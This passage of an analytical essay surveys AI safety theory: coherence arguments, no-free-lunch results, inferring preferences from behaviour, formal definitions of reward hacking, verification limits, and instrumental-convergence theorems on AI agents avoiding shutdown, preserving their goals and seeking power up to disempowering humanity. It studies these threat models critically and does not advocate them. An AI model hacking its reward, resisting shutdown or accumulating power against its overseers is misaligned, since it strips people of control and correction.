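This is compatible with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, even though an agent could violate its four axioms, because most of those axioms are about gambles. Shah points out that in a world without chance, they require only that preferences be transitive, so an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. An observer who sees one history can always attribute transitive preferences to the agent by ranking that history above the others.

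The obvious remedy is to restrict which utility functions count, but not every restriction helps. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that any policy in any environment is optimal under some reward function, even if reward functions can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, and not on the whole history. The proof gives a reward of 0 to every action the policy might take in a given state and penalises all the others. If the policy is deterministic, it is then the only optimal one.

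*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assumes that agents care only about the state of the world at some final time, and this restriction does exclude some behavior. Suppose an agent is in room A or room B and has one move left, in which it can stay or switch. A policy of always staying is optimal only if each room is at least as good as the other, which means the agent doesn't care which room it ends up in. The same is true of always switching. So if we assume that the agent does care, we can rule out two of its four possible policies.

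This conclusion requires knowing what the agent would do in both rooms. If we only see it start in A and stay there, we can't tell an agent that likes A from one that never moves.

How much content the conclusion regains depends on how we restrict the agent's preferences. Suppose there are ten rooms and the agent can reach any of them in its last move. It then has ten billion possible policies, each of which picks a destination for every starting room. If we assume only that the agent isn't indifferent between all ten rooms, we rule out only the roughly 3.6 million policies (0.04% of the total) that send each starting room to a different destination. If we assume that no two rooms are equally good, only ten policies are left, one for each room that might be the favourite.

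The essay argues that coherence was always meant to be about utility over "some specific stuff", and that people who call it empty have usually misunderstood it. A commenter asked why a real superintelligence should fit this restriction. The reply was that any system that makes and carries out long-term plans must behave roughly as though it were maximising utility over things far away in space or time.

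This is a good reason to use the restricted theorem for long-range planners. But the conclusion then depends heavily on the assumption that developers will build such planners, which doesn't follow from coherence. Shah's post is compatible with that assumption, because it argues only against inferring goals from intelligence alone, not against the claim that people are likely to build systems with goals.

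AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* grants that every behaviour fits some utility function, but argues that coherence can still make goal-directed behaviour more likely. A conclusion about likelihood can tell us something without ruling out any behaviour. However, the probability of each behaviour depends on how likely the different utility functions were to begin with, and coherence alone doesn't determine that.

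### No free lunch

Someone with no idea which possibilities are more likely might treat them all as equally likely. The *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and colleagues proved in the 1990s, imply that a learner who does this learns nothing about cases it hasn't seen.

Suppose a learner has to answer ten yes-or-no questions and has seen the correct answers to eight. The last two answers can be filled in four ways. Here is how many of the two the learner gets right under two possible predictions:

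| Correct answers | Predicts yes, yes | Predicts yes, no |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes, no | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes | 1 | 0 |
| no, no | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

The other two predictions also average 1. No method of learning from the first eight answers does better than guessing. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves this for any number of possible answers per question. If each question has *k* possible answers and every way of assigning them is equally likely, the expected error rate on unseen cases is (k − 1)/k for every algorithm. That is 50% for yes-or-no questions and 90% for questions with ten possible answers.

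*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) describes the same result in terms of belief. Before seeing any data, the learner considers all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers equally likely. The eight known answers eliminate all but four of these sets, and those four are still equally likely, so the learner has learned nothing about the remaining two questions.

In AI safety, the unseen cases are situations nobody has tested. If we can't draw conclusions about them without strong assumptions, a theory that avoids strong assumptions seems useless.

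Averaging over all probability distributions is itself a strong assumption. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that theorists do this because "we do not want to make any assumption" about the true distribution, then notes that the average treats all distributions as "equally likely". Assuming that all possibilities are equally likely is different from assuming nothing, and it leads to different conclusions.

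If every set of yes-or-no answers is equally likely, each unseen answer is an independent toss of a fair coin. Someone who believes this about 1,000 unseen questions should be more than 99% sure that between 45% and 55% of the answers are "yes". Someone who assumes nothing can say only that the share is between 0% and 100%. The equal-likelihood assumption also makes it impossible to learn from experience. In the 2011 paper's example, a green sky tomorrow would be just as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

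The earlier example of the missing test logs shows the same difference. Without any assumption about the unlogged runs, we can conclude only that the system's overall failure rate was between 1.8% and 11.8%. If we assume that every pattern of failures among the unlogged runs is equally likely, about half of them fail and the overall rate is about 6.8%, but it would be a mistake to call this the neutral estimate.

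*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) measures the strength of the assumption that all strings of bits of a given length are equally likely. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a string with a pattern has low complexity. Under this assumption, the chance that a string's complexity is at least *b* bits less than its length is at most 2^(1−b). For *b* = 21, that is less than one in a million. Making the assumption therefore means being almost certain that the world has no pattern that a short program could capture.

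Wolpert's own account, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), emphasises the match between a learning algorithm and the world. Suppose that in the example above "yes, yes" has a probability of 70% and the other three combinations have 10% each. A learner that predicts "yes, yes" then gets 80% of its answers right on average, and one that predicts "no, no" gets 20%. The two learners tie only when the probabilities favour neither, as when all four combinations are equally likely, so choosing between them requires some information about the world.

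Another version of no-free-lunch doesn't use an average. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David proved in 2014 that for every learner there is some task on which it probably does badly, although another learner does that task perfectly. In the table, each prediction gets both answers wrong in one of the four rows, however likely that row is.

So the objection is right about guarantees, since nobody can promise good performance on unseen cases without assuming something about them. The worst-case theorem still gives a definite conclusion about every possible learner from hardly any assumptions, though it doesn't show that failure is likely, or even that the bad task will ever come up.

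## The reply that weak assumptions give strong impossibility results

The worst-case no-free-lunch theorem can assume so little because its conclusion is negative. This suggests a third view, that theory with weak assumptions is best suited to *impossibility results*, proofs that no method can achieve a stated aim for every system in a class.

As a class of systems widens, it gets harder to prove that a test detects deception in every member, because the test has to be right about more systems, but it gets easier to prove that no test works for the whole class. That proof needs only one honest system and one deceptive system that give the same results on every permitted test. Any such test classifies both systems the same way, so it is wrong about one of them. The result also holds for every larger class that contains the two systems.

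But an impossibility result about a wide class is also logically weak. If no test works for all the systems that developers will train next year, then no test works for all possible systems. The reverse doesn't follow, because the two troublesome systems may be ones that nobody would train. So the result is no exception to the rule that weaker assumptions never support stronger conclusions. Developers still need to know whether it holds for the much smaller class of systems they work with.

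### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

An AI might learn what people want by inferring a reward function from their behaviour, which researchers call *inverse reinforcement learning*. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot determine what a person wants, however much of it the AI sees.

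Mindermann and Armstrong model a person as having two parts. The reward function R represents what the person wants, and the *planner* p is everything that turns those wants into actions, including skill, bias and error. Applying p to R gives the person's policy, p(R). To make the AI's task as easy as possible, they assume it already knows the whole policy, so further observation can't help.

Take someone who always picks tea over coffee. Here are three explanations:

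| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What she wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Indifferent: picks tea whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Neither in particular |
| Perverse: picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |

All three predict the same behaviour. The indifferent planner ignores the rewards, so it predicts that behaviour under any other reward function too, including one in which she strongly wants coffee. This proves the theorem that for every policy and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy.

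Suppose an assistant has to order a drink for her, and rewards can range from −1 to 1. If it orders tea when she rates tea −1 and coffee 1, the reward is 2 points lower than for the best choice, the largest loss possible. Ordering coffee has the same worst case. Tossing a coin reduces the worst average loss to 1. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a general theorem that an assistant that has no information about the reward function can't guarantee a loss of less than half the maximum.

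### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

The perverse explanation is silly, and an obvious remedy is to prefer simpler explanations, which is how people usually escape no-free-lunch results. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, and show that all three explanations in the table are close to the simplest possible.

Suppose the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour is 1,000,000 bits long. Any explanation that fits must generate that behaviour once we apply its planner to its reward, so it can't be much shorter than a million bits. The rational, indifferent and perverse explanations are only slightly longer. Each consists of the behaviour program plus a short instruction, such as "give 1 to whatever this program does and 0 to everything else, then pick the highest". If the instruction is 200 bits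 long, the explanation is 1,000,200 bits long.

A reasonable explanation must also separate the person's wants from their mistakes. One such mistake is anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. The explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, so the behaviour doesn't determine these details. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that a reasonable explanation is probably longer than the silly ones. They argue for this conjecture informally, because a precise definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem.

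Weak assumptions are enough to prove that simplicity fails to separate a person's wants from their exact opposite. Reversing both parts of any explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and also pursues the opposite of what they want, leaves the behaviour the same and makes the program at most slightly longer.

I think this needs a qualification. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a gap of only 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. The proof allows gaps of that size. But the size and direction of the gap depend partly on the programming language, for instance on whether its built-in search finds the highest or lowest value, and the choice of language is not evidence about the person.

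The AI needs what Mindermann and Armstrong call *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how they plan that nobody can deduce from observation alone. One example is that people usually choose what they prefer, which implies that the tea drinker wants tea. In a common precise version, people choose each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. If she picks tea 73% of the time, tea's reward must exceed coffee's by ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. Mindermann and Armstrong think this version is too strong because it treats mistakes as random when many are systematic. They hope that some weaker assumption, combined with enough data, will suffice.

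Evidence other than behaviour may help too. An appendix to the preprint of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* gives the example of Alice, who has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose. In this hand the two reward functions are opposites. Examining her decision procedure could distinguish them, since in one case she estimates her chances from the cards and in the other from Bob's manner. But anyone examining it has to assume something about what its internal variables stand for.

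### When a proxy is safe to optimise

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves an impossibility result about *proxies*, reward functions that stand in for the true one during training. Write J₁ and J₂ for the average total reward that a policy earns under two reward functions. The two are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If there are no such policies, the two are *unhackable*, and a change that improves the proxy score can never reduce the true one.

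The paper's example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. Suppose the proxy rewards only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, it has eight possible policies, and the proxy is unhackable. Any policy the proxy prefers to another cleans at least one more of the two rewarded rooms, and the other policy can make up for at most one room by cleaning the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen.

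Now let the robot clean each room with some probability, and return to the proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom:

| | Attic | Bedroom | Kitchen | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 100% | 50% | 1.95 | 2.45 |
| After | 100% | 100% | 40% | 2.00 | 2.40 |

The proxy score has gone up and the true score has gone down, so the pair is hackable after all. The paper proves that, among all policies, including randomised ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

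The proof relies on average reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. A policy that randomises can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction. Unless the two reward functions imply the same trade-offs, some small shift raises one score and lowers the other. The result still holds if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both sets leave room for small shifts. In the table, both policies are within 0.05 of the highest possible proxy score.

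The result changes for a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies in a finite environment, because there are gaps between its members. The paper proves that if at least two policies in the set visit states or take actions with different frequencies, then for any true reward there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to that reward. But checking that a particular proxy is unhackable requires knowing how the true reward ranks the policies, and designers use a proxy because they can't write the true reward down.

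*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition "clearly too restrictive". It argues that a definition of reward hacking should separate reasonable proxies from unrelated ones, and should set a level of true reward below which hacking has occurred. The robot's true score fell by only 0.05, which few owners would call hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* concedes that its definition may be too strict. The definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy and very well on the true reward, which training is unlikely to find.

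### What designers can learn from an impossibility result

Both theorems can still help people avoid approaches that won't work. More observed behaviour and a bias towards simple explanations aren't enough for an AI to learn people's preferences, so its designers must also assume something about how people plan. No simplified reward is unhackable over all randomised policies, so anyone who wants a safe proxy must restrict the policies, limit the optimisation or avoid optimising a reward. Neither theorem identifies the right assumption or restriction.

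Some results also quantify the effect of dropping an assumption. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) considers people and AI systems that exchange messages until they nearly agree about the value of some objective. Let ε be the tolerated disagreement and δ the tolerated chance of failure. By an earlier result, two agents with the same prior beliefs need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. Nayebi drops the assumption of a shared prior and gets a bound on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²), where D is the number of possible states of the task.

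If the task has 40 yes-or-no features, D is about 1.1 trillion. With ε = δ = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the bound rises from 1,000 messages to 1.1 trillion. This is an upper limit on the messages the agents need, so a better method might use fewer. But Nayebi also proves a lower bound, which shows that no shortcut exists when the number of tasks or agents grows exponentially.

Nayebi assumes rational, cooperative agents, and he argues that we should avoid in practice whatever is inefficient even for them, because real conditions are worse. This is sensible advice about the agents, but the tasks are not a best case, because the bound must also cover tasks with no structure that would make agreement easier. Nayebi therefore discusses conditions that make alignment more feasible, including ways to keep the task space from growing too large.

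### Worst cases and the systems people train

The same gap between a worst case and an ordinary one appears in recent work on verifying AI systems. In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) imagines a gatekeeper who reads AI-written programs and must decide whether to run them. One rule is that a program must never open a certain safe. Someone who watches a program for long enough will catch any violation, but no rulebook with mechanically checkable evidence can certify every safe program and no unsafe ones.

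For example, a program might go through the even numbers above 2 and open the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The safe stays closed if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying that the program will never open it means proving the conjecture. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever open the safe.

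In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstruction was "adversarial rather than typical". The gatekeeper can also avoid the obstruction by refusing some safe programs. It needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. For instance, it could admit only programs that contain no instruction for opening the safe. This would exclude the Goldbach program even if the conjecture is true, but that would matter to few users.

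Similar qualifications apply to other results. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves that no universal procedure can certify the safety of highly expressive AI "infallibly, completely, and tractably". The theorem doesn't apply to a developer who gives up completeness and deploys only systems that a checker can certify. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant case beyond a certain complexity, and presents this as a reason to move to proof-based verification. Despite its title, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that hardness results don't make every restricted system hard to verify.

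*The Alignment Trap* (2025) lists five "pillars" of impossibility and includes a theorem that safe policies have *measure zero*, roughly meaning that a randomly picked policy has no chance of being safe. But developers don't pick policies at random. Someone with a ruler can draw a straight line through a given point, even though a random line has no chance of passing exactly through it.

### How well language models infer preferences

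Language models are a good test of how much Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem matters in practice. The models' training text is full of people explaining one another's behaviour, so they have had ample opportunity to learn normative assumptions. These include, for example, that a champion who wins a chess match for a large prize presumably wanted to win, while a parent who beats a small child at chess may have been trying to lose.

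Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* that some models interpret choices much as people do. They had models rank 47 choices between groups of items, such as choosing one sweet over two others, by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Both rankings closely matched the predictions of a theory that treats the chooser as nearly rational.

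That assumption is partly false. On a set of 9,831 choices between gambles, people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with picking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while GPT-4o's predictions of those choices had a correlation of 0.94. The models that Liu and colleagues tested date from 2024, but the result illustrates a lasting difficulty, which is that a model can learn the normative assumptions people make about each other, along with their errors.

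Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a harder test in *JARVIS-Bench*. They collected daily logs from 42 people over 28 to 44 days, along with each person's answers to 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, and asked 54 models to predict those answers. Random guessing among the four options would score 25%. The models averaged 34.8% with no information about the person and 47.2% with the full log. The best score from the log alone was 55.0%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score overall, 73.2%, when it was also given a profile of the person and a deliberately vague summary of their survey answers.

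The 34.8% reflects what models assume about people in general, and the log adds about 12 points. Scores with the log are somewhat inflated because about half the events are synthetic and contain planted clues to the survey answers. For four representative models, removing these events lowered accuracy with the log by 2 to 11 points.

Other tests also found that models have trouble with individual users' preferences. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), no model exceeded 76% accuracy at judging responses by a particular user's preferences. All 25 frontier models in *HorizonBench* (2026) picked preferences that users had since abandoned, and did so more often than chance errors would explain. The models had to infer each change from a life event, because the user never described it as a change of preference. In *Beyond expert users* (2026), five models recommended items well when they had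 the user's full preferences at the start, but none did as well when it had to learn them in conversation. Some of those users were still forming their preferences as they talked. Mindermann and Armstrong's proof doesn't cover this difficulty, because it assumes that the person has a fixed reward function.

The theorem concerns a learner with no normative assumptions, so these scores neither confirm nor refute it. It would still be true if GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%, and it therefore can't explain why the models fall short. They may fall short because a few weeks of someone's life reveal only some of that person's preferences.

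The theorem does apply to the people who write the benchmarks, because they can't score a guess about what someone wants without first deciding what counts as wanting it. Zhang and colleagues treat each participant's survey answer as correct by definition. This is a reasonable normative assumption, but an accurate model will look wrong when a participant misjudges their own habits or tastes.

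## Whether an AI's behaviour can be predicted without knowing its goals

Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants. In a better-known AI safety argument, Bostrom (2012) tries to do the reverse and predict behaviour from almost any set of wants. *The Superintelligent Will* starts from the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (something an agent wants for its own sake), so that a brilliant AI might want only to calculate the digits of pi.

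Bostrom thinks we can predict some of an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goals, because the same means are useful for many different goals. He calls this instrumental convergence. The means he lists are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For example, an AI that wants digits of pi and an AI that wants paperclips will each produce more of what they want if nobody switches them off.

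Besides instrumental convergence, Bostrom mentions two ways to predict what a superintelligent agent will want. If its designers are competent, it will pursue the goal they gave it, and if they copied a human mind, it may have inherited human motives. Both methods require information about the particular system. Instrumental convergence requires only that the agent is good at finding means to its goal and that the goal extends into the future.

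The prediction is imprecise even in Bostrom's own account. A superintelligent agent may think of plans that would never occur to us, so we can expect it to seek resources but not predict how it will get them. The prediction also has exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, and one without efficient technology might use up more in acquiring extra resources than it gains from them.

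### Counting the goals that favour shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this argument into a theorem. As a toy case, suppose an AI must choose one of 100 states and stay in it for good. One state is shutdown, and the other 99 are different ways of carrying on. If we give every state a value at random, with no ties, each is equally likely to get the highest value, so shutdown is the AI's best choice in 1 case in 100.

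The theorem holds whether or not the values are random. If a reward function makes shutdown the best state, swapping shutdown's value with another state's makes that other state the best. There are 99 other states, so every reward function that favours shutdown has 99 rearranged versions that favour something else, and two different starting functions never produce the same version. Turner and colleagues prove only that the rearrangements favouring shutdown never outnumber those favouring the alternatives. A later theorem from the same line of work gives the ratio, here 99 to 1 for the alternatives.

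"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the *power* of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals. If each state's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, an agent that can choose between two states can expect 2/3, and one that can choose among 99 can expect 0.99. Avoiding shutdown therefore counts as seeking power, because shutdown leaves the agent stuck in one state.

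The theorem allows any assignment of rewards to states, so it assumes little about the agent's goals, but it makes strong assumptions about the agent's behaviour and environment. The agent's policy must be optimal, and the environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent. For the shutdown result, the agent must also maximise its average reward over the long run, so the rewards in states it only passes through don't matter.

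The assumption that the AI is patient makes a large difference. Suppose the 99 states are at the end of a corridor, and the AI's first move is either to shut down or to enter the corridor. If the values of the states are random, an AI that cares only about its next state compares shutdown with the corridor and prefers shutdown half the time. A patient AI compares shutdown with the 99 states and prefers shutdown 1 time in 100.

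The phrase "most goals" can also mislead, because the count gives every rearrangement the same weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some goals are more likely than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They answer that it may be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking, which may be true but doesn't follow from the theorem.

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a much weaker condition. A decision procedure is *retargetable* if rearranging the agent's goals changes its choices in the corresponding way. Turner and Tadepalli found that many quite different decision procedures meet this condition, and proved that it is enough to produce a tendency to seek power.

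In the toy case, an agent that picked one of the 100 states at random would end up in shutdown 1 time in 100, the same rate as for optimal agents. The rate depends on the number of alternatives and has very little to do with the agent's intelligence.

### Which kinds of power every agent wants

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, objects that these theorems still assume a special kind of goal, in which rewards add up over time. Tarsney instead models an agent moving through a decision tree, a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of finitely many outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, but we don't know its utility function. Our uncertainty about that function can take any form that treats all outcomes alike, rules no utility function out, and gives zero probability to the agent being indifferent between all outcomes.

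A ranking of situations could help us predict this agent to three different degrees:

- It is *weakly convergent* if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one.
- It is *strictly convergent* if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher-ranked one.
- It is *absolutely convergent* if the agent chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1.

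In each case this must hold for every permitted distribution of goals.

Tarsney measures an agent's power by the *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. One situation gives an agent more power than another by *inclusion* if it offers every lottery the other offers and some more. A more demanding condition is *interiority*, where one situation extends the other's set of lotteries in every direction.

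Suppose there are three outcomes, red, green and blue, and an agent in situation B faces a one-third chance of each. In situation A, it can either keep those odds or raise the chance of red to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. This relation, where A offers every option in B and more, is called inclusion. An agent that likes red more than the average colour chooses A, and any other agent is indifferent and tosses a coin. An agent with unknown goals is therefore more likely to choose A than B, but not certain to. Tarsney proves that inclusion is strictly convergent in general.

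If A instead lets the agent raise the chance of *any* colour to 1/2, we have interiority, which is absolutely convergent because every agent that prefers some colours to others gains from it. An agent that values the colours at 1, 0.5 and 0 expects 0.5 in situation B and 0.625 in A. It would accept up to a 20% risk of getting its worst colour for the chance to be in A.

These results give some support to Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually choose to do nothing, which gives it the same lottery as being destroyed. An agent given information can ignore it. Survival and information therefore never shrink the set of available lotteries, at least in an idealised world where neither requires giving anything up. But nearly all real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney concedes that inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank such choices.

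A natural way to rank more situations is to ignore which outcomes are involved and ask only how wide a range of lotteries the agent can choose from. Counting end states does something similar. It doesn't always work. Suppose one option gives red, green and blue chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The other lets the agent choose between 1/3, 1/2, 1/6 and 1/6, 2/3, 1/6. If we swap the names of red and green, the second option contains everything in the first and more. Yet a random agent is equally likely to choose either option, because all that matters is whether it prefers red or green. (Tarsney proves that the prediction becomes strict again if, after the renaming, the smaller set of lotteries is in the interior of the larger one.)

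### Why no measure of power covers every choice

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no refinement of this idea can rank all situations and still make predictions that hold for every permitted distribution of goals. The proof gives a pair of situations that cannot be ranked this way.

Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first situation, the agent can veto one outcome, and the other nine then have probability 1/9 each. In the second, it can boost one outcome to probability 3/12, and the other nine then have probability 1/12 each. Which situation gives the agent more power?

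| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 1/9 | 3/12 |

The easily pleased agent vetoes the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent boosts the one good outcome. The veto is therefore the safe prediction under a distribution that puts almost all the probability on easily pleased agents, and the boost is the safe prediction under one that puts almost all of it on hard-to-please agents. Both distributions treat the ten outcomes alike, and a small adjustment ensures that neither rules out any utility function, so no single ranking of the veto and the boost works for both.

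We can make a prediction here if we assume more about the goals. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, about 89% of agents choose the boost. But that figure depends on the assumption about how values are distributed, and not knowing the agent's goals doesn't justify that assumption.

### Agents that could get almost everything

The prediction improves if the agent has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could choose any lottery over outcomes, so no expected utility maximiser ranks anything above it, and most alternatives are strictly worse. Because expected utility changes smoothly with what the agent can do, nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about AI agents with a realistic chance of controlling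 everything than about agents with many rivals, where even the strongest has no such chance and trying is risky.

How hard an agent would try to gain power still depends on its goals. If a bid for absolute power either succeeds or leaves the agent with its worst outcome, the hard-to-please agent would make the bid even with a 74% chance of failure, because it expects only 3/12 from the boost. The easily pleased agent already gets 1 from the veto, so it would accept no risk.

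Tarsney adds that power in this sense isn't always at someone else's expense. If a group of friends will accept any pizza topping that one of them suggests, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer, power becomes at least partly competitive, but the theorems don't cover that. An agent might also dislike power-seeking in itself, in which case no prediction about the agent could be certain. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly random.

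### A superintelligence with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument Bostrom's assumption that an AI's goals are random. The paper imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who has desires about whole ways the world could be, including which action she takes. Our beliefs about her desires must meet three conditions. We expect her to like every possible world equally. We think she is as likely to like a world more than expected by any given amount as she is to like it less by that amount. And we can't infer how much she likes some worlds from how much she likes others.

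Under these conditions, if Sia makes a single choice between two actions, she is always equally likely to choose either, even if one is seizing a power station and the other is dancing. With three or more actions, the odds can be uneven, and Gallow finds three biases.

The first bias is towards actions that leave less to chance, and it requires the further assumption that values follow a normal distribution. Suppose one action leads to a certain world, and two others each lead to one of two worlds depending on a coin toss. The average of two values tends to be middling, so the certain action is more likely than either gamble to be the best of the three, and also more likely to be the worst. Sia picks it about 37% of the time and each of the gambles about 32%. This bias is small, and it doesn't obviously favour anything on Bostrom's list. If Sia can't foresee what she would do after improving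 her own mind, the bias counts against improving it.

Sia is also biased towards keeping her desires. In Gallow's example, she can keep them and then choose between prizes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her take *a*. She changes them only if she prefers "change and get *a*" to both "keep and get *a*" and "keep and get *b*". If each of the three is equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. Gallow considers this the most plausible item on Bostrom's list.

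The remaining bias is towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose each day for ten days Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. The first prize is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits the other nine times.

Gallow shows that this is not a preference for survival, because having more choices later can mean a greater chance of dying. Suppose that in each of ten rounds Sia can stop and live, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, choose again. She has eleven possible plans, since she can plan to stop in any of the ten rounds or never to stop. If she is equally likely to adopt each plan and then sticks to it, she has a ten in eleven chance of playing at least once.

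Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". Someone asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't likely to say either. So even if the biases make Sia more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it doesn't follow that she is likely to do so. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

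A serious weakness of this analysis is its assumption that Sia's liking for one world is independent of her liking for another. An agent that values a world with a billion paperclips almost certainly values a world with a billion and one. Suppose the first day's prize is a mug and the other nine are nearly identical pencils. Sia waits nine times out of ten if she values each prize independently, but only about half the time if she values all the pencils alike, because there are then effectively two prizes. Realistic goals would therefore change the size of the biases Gallow describes, and could produce others that the paper doesn't find. The same problem affects any method that counts end states as though the agent's value for each were drawn independently.

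Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, challenges an earlier step in the argument. Bostrom's claim that an agent has reason to gather vast resources assumes that doing so "promotes" almost any goal, and whether it does depends on what promoting a goal means. Sharadin examines two kinds of philosophers' accounts, one based on probability and the other on fit, and argues that neither supports the alarming conclusion.

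### From useful to catastrophic

Even if power is useful for nearly every goal, it takes several more steps to get to a disaster. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
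- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals. It doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Goal Realization is about whether the money would be useful, while Goal Pursuit also depends on everything else the agent wants. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is an even stronger claim, since most people who want a salary don't want to rule the world.

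Turner and colleagues prove a theorem about avoiding shutdown, but they only conjecture that optimal agents would also gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad points out that an agent could want to stay switched on to save the whales. Resistance to shutdown therefore doesn't show that an agent is dangerous, although it would make a dangerous agent harder to stop.

One of Thorstad's objections uses the theorem's own method but replaces the shutdown state with *Dreamland*, a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 200 states, the toy case has 299 in total, and the AI's favourite state is in Dreamland in 200 of 299 cases, or about 67%. With 10,000 states in Dreamland, the figure is 99%.

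If the number of states determines how likely an agent is to go somewhere, then we could make most AI agents harmless by offering them a big enough Dreamland, and the danger would be easy to fix. Anyone who finds this absurd will probably reply that a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike and treat them as one. But then the number of states doesn't determine how likely the agent is to go there, and the original argument about shutdown assumed that it does.

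A defender could answer that an agent outside Dreamland can count sheep too. If it can reproduce every Dreamland state on its own computers, the outside world again has more states than Dreamland, and the count favours staying outside. This answers the sheep-counting objection, but it doesn't justify using the count as a source of probabilities, because the count still depends on how finely somebody has divided the world into states.

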